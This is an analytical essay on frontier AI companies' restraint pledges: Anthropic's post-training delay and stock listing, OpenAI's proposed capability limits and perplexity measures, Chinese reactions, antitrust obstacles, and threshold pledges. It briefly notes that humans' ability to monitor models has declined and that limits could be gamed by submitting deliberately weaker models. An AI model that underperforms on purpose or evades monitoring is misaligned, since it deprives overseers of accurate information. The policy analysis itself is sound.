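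Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The delay is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

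If Anthropic finished four to six such models a year, the rule would apply for two weeks each time, or 56 to 84 days in total. During that time its researchers could keep using the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's extra help. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days rather than two weeks, and to let a regulator extend it. A company's voluntary compliance with a two-week rule is only weak evidence of how it would behave under a three-month one.

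The rule would be difficult to check even with good access. An experiment that makes a model's reasoning more reliable could count as safety work, capabilities work or both, and Anthropic decides which. Evaluators could sample the disputed cases and publish how the company classified them. Without a record like this, the exemption could gradually expand until the rule restricted almost nothing.

### The stock market listing

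Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published the essay eleven days later, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. A pledge is a signal of sincerity only if an insincere company would lose more than it would gain by making it. If investors reward a company for announcing restraint, an insincere company also has a reason to announce it.

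However, the share price is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The essay also contained commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped it build faster, and Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their issue price of $83 the week before. They had recovered to about $92 by the last close before the essay.

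Investors also knew about the delay before the listing. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company reported the delay as a risk to its business, which is evidence against the most cynical theory, that Amodei invented it to lift the share price.

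The timing of the publicity about the delay is easier to doubt. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before the listing, so the products that would bring in near-term revenue arrived on time. Tech Trenches also describes an earlier sacrifice that got much less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of restraint than the six-week delay, because the company gave up more and publicised it less at the time. But this account too comes from Amodei, who gave it long after the decision.

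The listing could make future pledges harder to keep, since shareholders who bought into a fast-growing company may object to a long pause. It could also make pledges somewhat easier to check, because a listed company has to report regularly to investors, and competitors and governments can compare the dated statements in those reports with what the company said elsewhere.

### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later the same day. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said OpenAI considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They did not announce a new delay in response to Anthropic's.

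*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would make this complaint, but a company that only wanted its competitors to slow down could make it too.

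OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence that would rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to focus on whether humans can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

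It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words.

OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity. Competitors could copy this unilateral step at once, and they would learn something from the figures about how fast OpenAI is moving. Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. The figure depends on the text that testers choose, and later training can give two models with the same perplexity very different abilities. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would also try to make its model look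 worse, which is much easier than making it look better because the company could submit a weaker model.

OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. It added that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. Almost any company could make that promise, because each would decide for itself whether its system was under control.

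The two statements appeared within hours of each other, but a proposal like OpenAI's probably took longer than that to prepare. OpenAI may have timed the release of a text it had already written, or both companies may have been reacting to the same events that autumn. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's pledge changed what OpenAI intended to do.

### How the proposals look from China

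Anthropic's own texts partly support China Daily's charge that Amodei's proposal was self-serving, and they help explain why Chinese readers might see it as an attempt at containment. In September Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he summarised his third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Diario TI reports that he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten limits on Chinese laboratories' access to computing power and to disrupt their efforts to copy American models, so that democracies could lock in their lead.

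The Decoder, a Western publication, noticed the same pattern in an essay that Amodei published in June. It called the essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because he imagined cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

A sincere company could hold both positions. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he needs America to have a lead before he can recommend using any of it for safety. Export controls help provide that lead. But a company that only wanted to hold back its Chinese competitors would ask for the same two things, so Beijing learns little about whether the company is sincere.

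China would learn more from an offer that gave up some of the advantage over it. For example, Anthropic could support easier access to chips for Chinese developers that admitted evaluators on the same terms as METR. Anthropic cannot change the export rules itself, but it lobbies on them, and its position would be visible. The offer would be risky, because the extra chips would strengthen Chinese developers immediately, while the evaluators could lose their access at any time.

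Some Chinese critics of American proposals have not rejected cooperation on safety. If Kendra Schaefer is right that China takes the risks seriously, it objects mostly to the terms. The social media account linked to Chinese state media did not rule out substantive talks, but said the United States should first make its safety rules work at home.

Amodei's call for legislation could matter more in Beijing than his company's delay. He wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and to let regulators block training when a company's safeguards are inadequate for it. Such a law would meet the demand that America regulate itself first, but an announcement that a single company can withdraw would not.

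### Why competition law favours separate announcements

Anthropic and OpenAI could not simply sign a contract to delay their next models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering whether they had good effects, and could see a joint delay as such an agreement. A company that decides alone to delay a product makes no agreement, and a competitor does not break Section 1 merely by doing the same afterwards for its own reasons.

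An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society that forbade its members to compete on price argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

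Even a public statement can lead to an antitrust complaint if it sounds like an offer to competitors. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the advertising company Valassis of inviting a competitor to collude, because Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would respond to the competitor's prices. Valassis settled. An AI company's chief executive who said "we will delay our model if our competitors delay theirs" might invite a similar complaint, particularly now that Anthropic is a listed company and holds investor calls.

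A company that promises restraint only if its competitors do the same avoids restraining itself alone, but its promise resembles an invitation to collude. The law therefore pushes companies towards unconditional promises, which are legally safer but are the riskiest kind in game theory, because a competitor can take advantage of them.

Antitrust law leaves companies some room to cooperate. Courts tend to be more lenient about shared safety standards and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition, so a common test for dangerous capabilities would be legally safer than a common start date for training. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic in admitting evaluators carries little legal risk, because admitting them restricts nobody's output. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind all of them. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination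 are legally difficult and would need government support. A statute could explicitly permit them, or it could impose the same limit on every company and make an agreement between them unnecessary.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

Researchers could also sign a threshold pledge, a promise to stop working on frontier AI that takes effect only once enough others have signed. Until then everyone keeps working, so nobody gives up a job without changing anything.

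The assurance game shows why a threshold pledge might work. As long as the other signatories keep their word, a researcher who signs gets a payoff of 4 for mutual restraint if the pledge takes effect and 2 for a mutual race if it does not. Signers don't risk the payoff of 0 for restraining alone, so someone who wants the industry to stop has little reason not to sign.

It works much less well on people who want everyone else to stop while they carry on. They would sign only if their own signature might be the one that reached the threshold, which is very unlikely when the threshold is 1,000.

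The number of signatures could also overstate the effect. If the pledge took effect at 1,000 signatures and a quarter of the signatories kept working, only 750 people would stop. More than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", but asking a government to prepare for a slowdown is far easier than giving up a salary, so that total is weak evidence of how many would sign a promise to stop work. As AI does more of the research, a walkout by people will slow it less.

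The threshold is hard to set. If it counted only the total number of signatories, the pledge might take effect when nearly all of them worked for one cautious company, which would then fall behind the others. A fairer rule would require signatures from, say, half of the researchers at each of five leading companies. But if each company had a 70% chance of reaching its quota, independently of the others, the chance that all five did would be only about 17%. Including Chinese laboratories would make the pledge more useful internationally but probably even harder to trigger, since their staff might face more pressure from employers and the state.

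Outsiders could usually confirm a resignation easily, and a company that lost half of its researchers could not hide it for long. It would be much harder to check whether someone who stayed in the job had kept a promise to avoid certain projects. The organisers would also have to decide whether to publish the signatories' names before the pledge took effect. Publishing them would let people judge how close the pledge was to taking effect, but would expose the first signatories to retaliation. A secret list would require everyone to trust whoever kept it.

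### How far the matching has gone

Amodei expects companies to match one another through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times, and he thinks customers and the press can have a similar influence. Such pressure could plausibly spread practices like embedded evaluators, which require little of a company and may attract staff. It is less likely to spread long delays, because a company that falls behind becomes less appealing to recruits. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

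Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators is the best example so far of a pledge that other companies have matched. OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic, and by the end of September six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's pledge may have helped, but the accord also followed a summer of alarming incidents and had the president's support. The accord is also weaker than Anthropic's pledge. A company could satisfy it by having an auditor read selected documents, while METR's team works inside Anthropic and can publish what it finds.

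Companies have matched each other less clearly on delays. OpenAI's pause in September came before Anthropic announced its own, and OpenAI attributes its pause to safety and security work, so it is not clear that either company slowed down because the other had. Both have shown that they can pause some of their training and survive commercially, which may make the next pause easier to justify to investors.

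No Chinese developer appears to have made a comparable promise in response to either Anthropic's evaluator pledge or its delay. Amodei's labour-market mechanism would put little pressure on Chinese companies, because they and American companies compete much less for the same recruits and customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules at home and then trying to extend them abroad. It lists as one advantage that slower American progress would also slow China. That slowdown would not persuade anyone in China to limit AI, so it could not replace a Chinese pledge.
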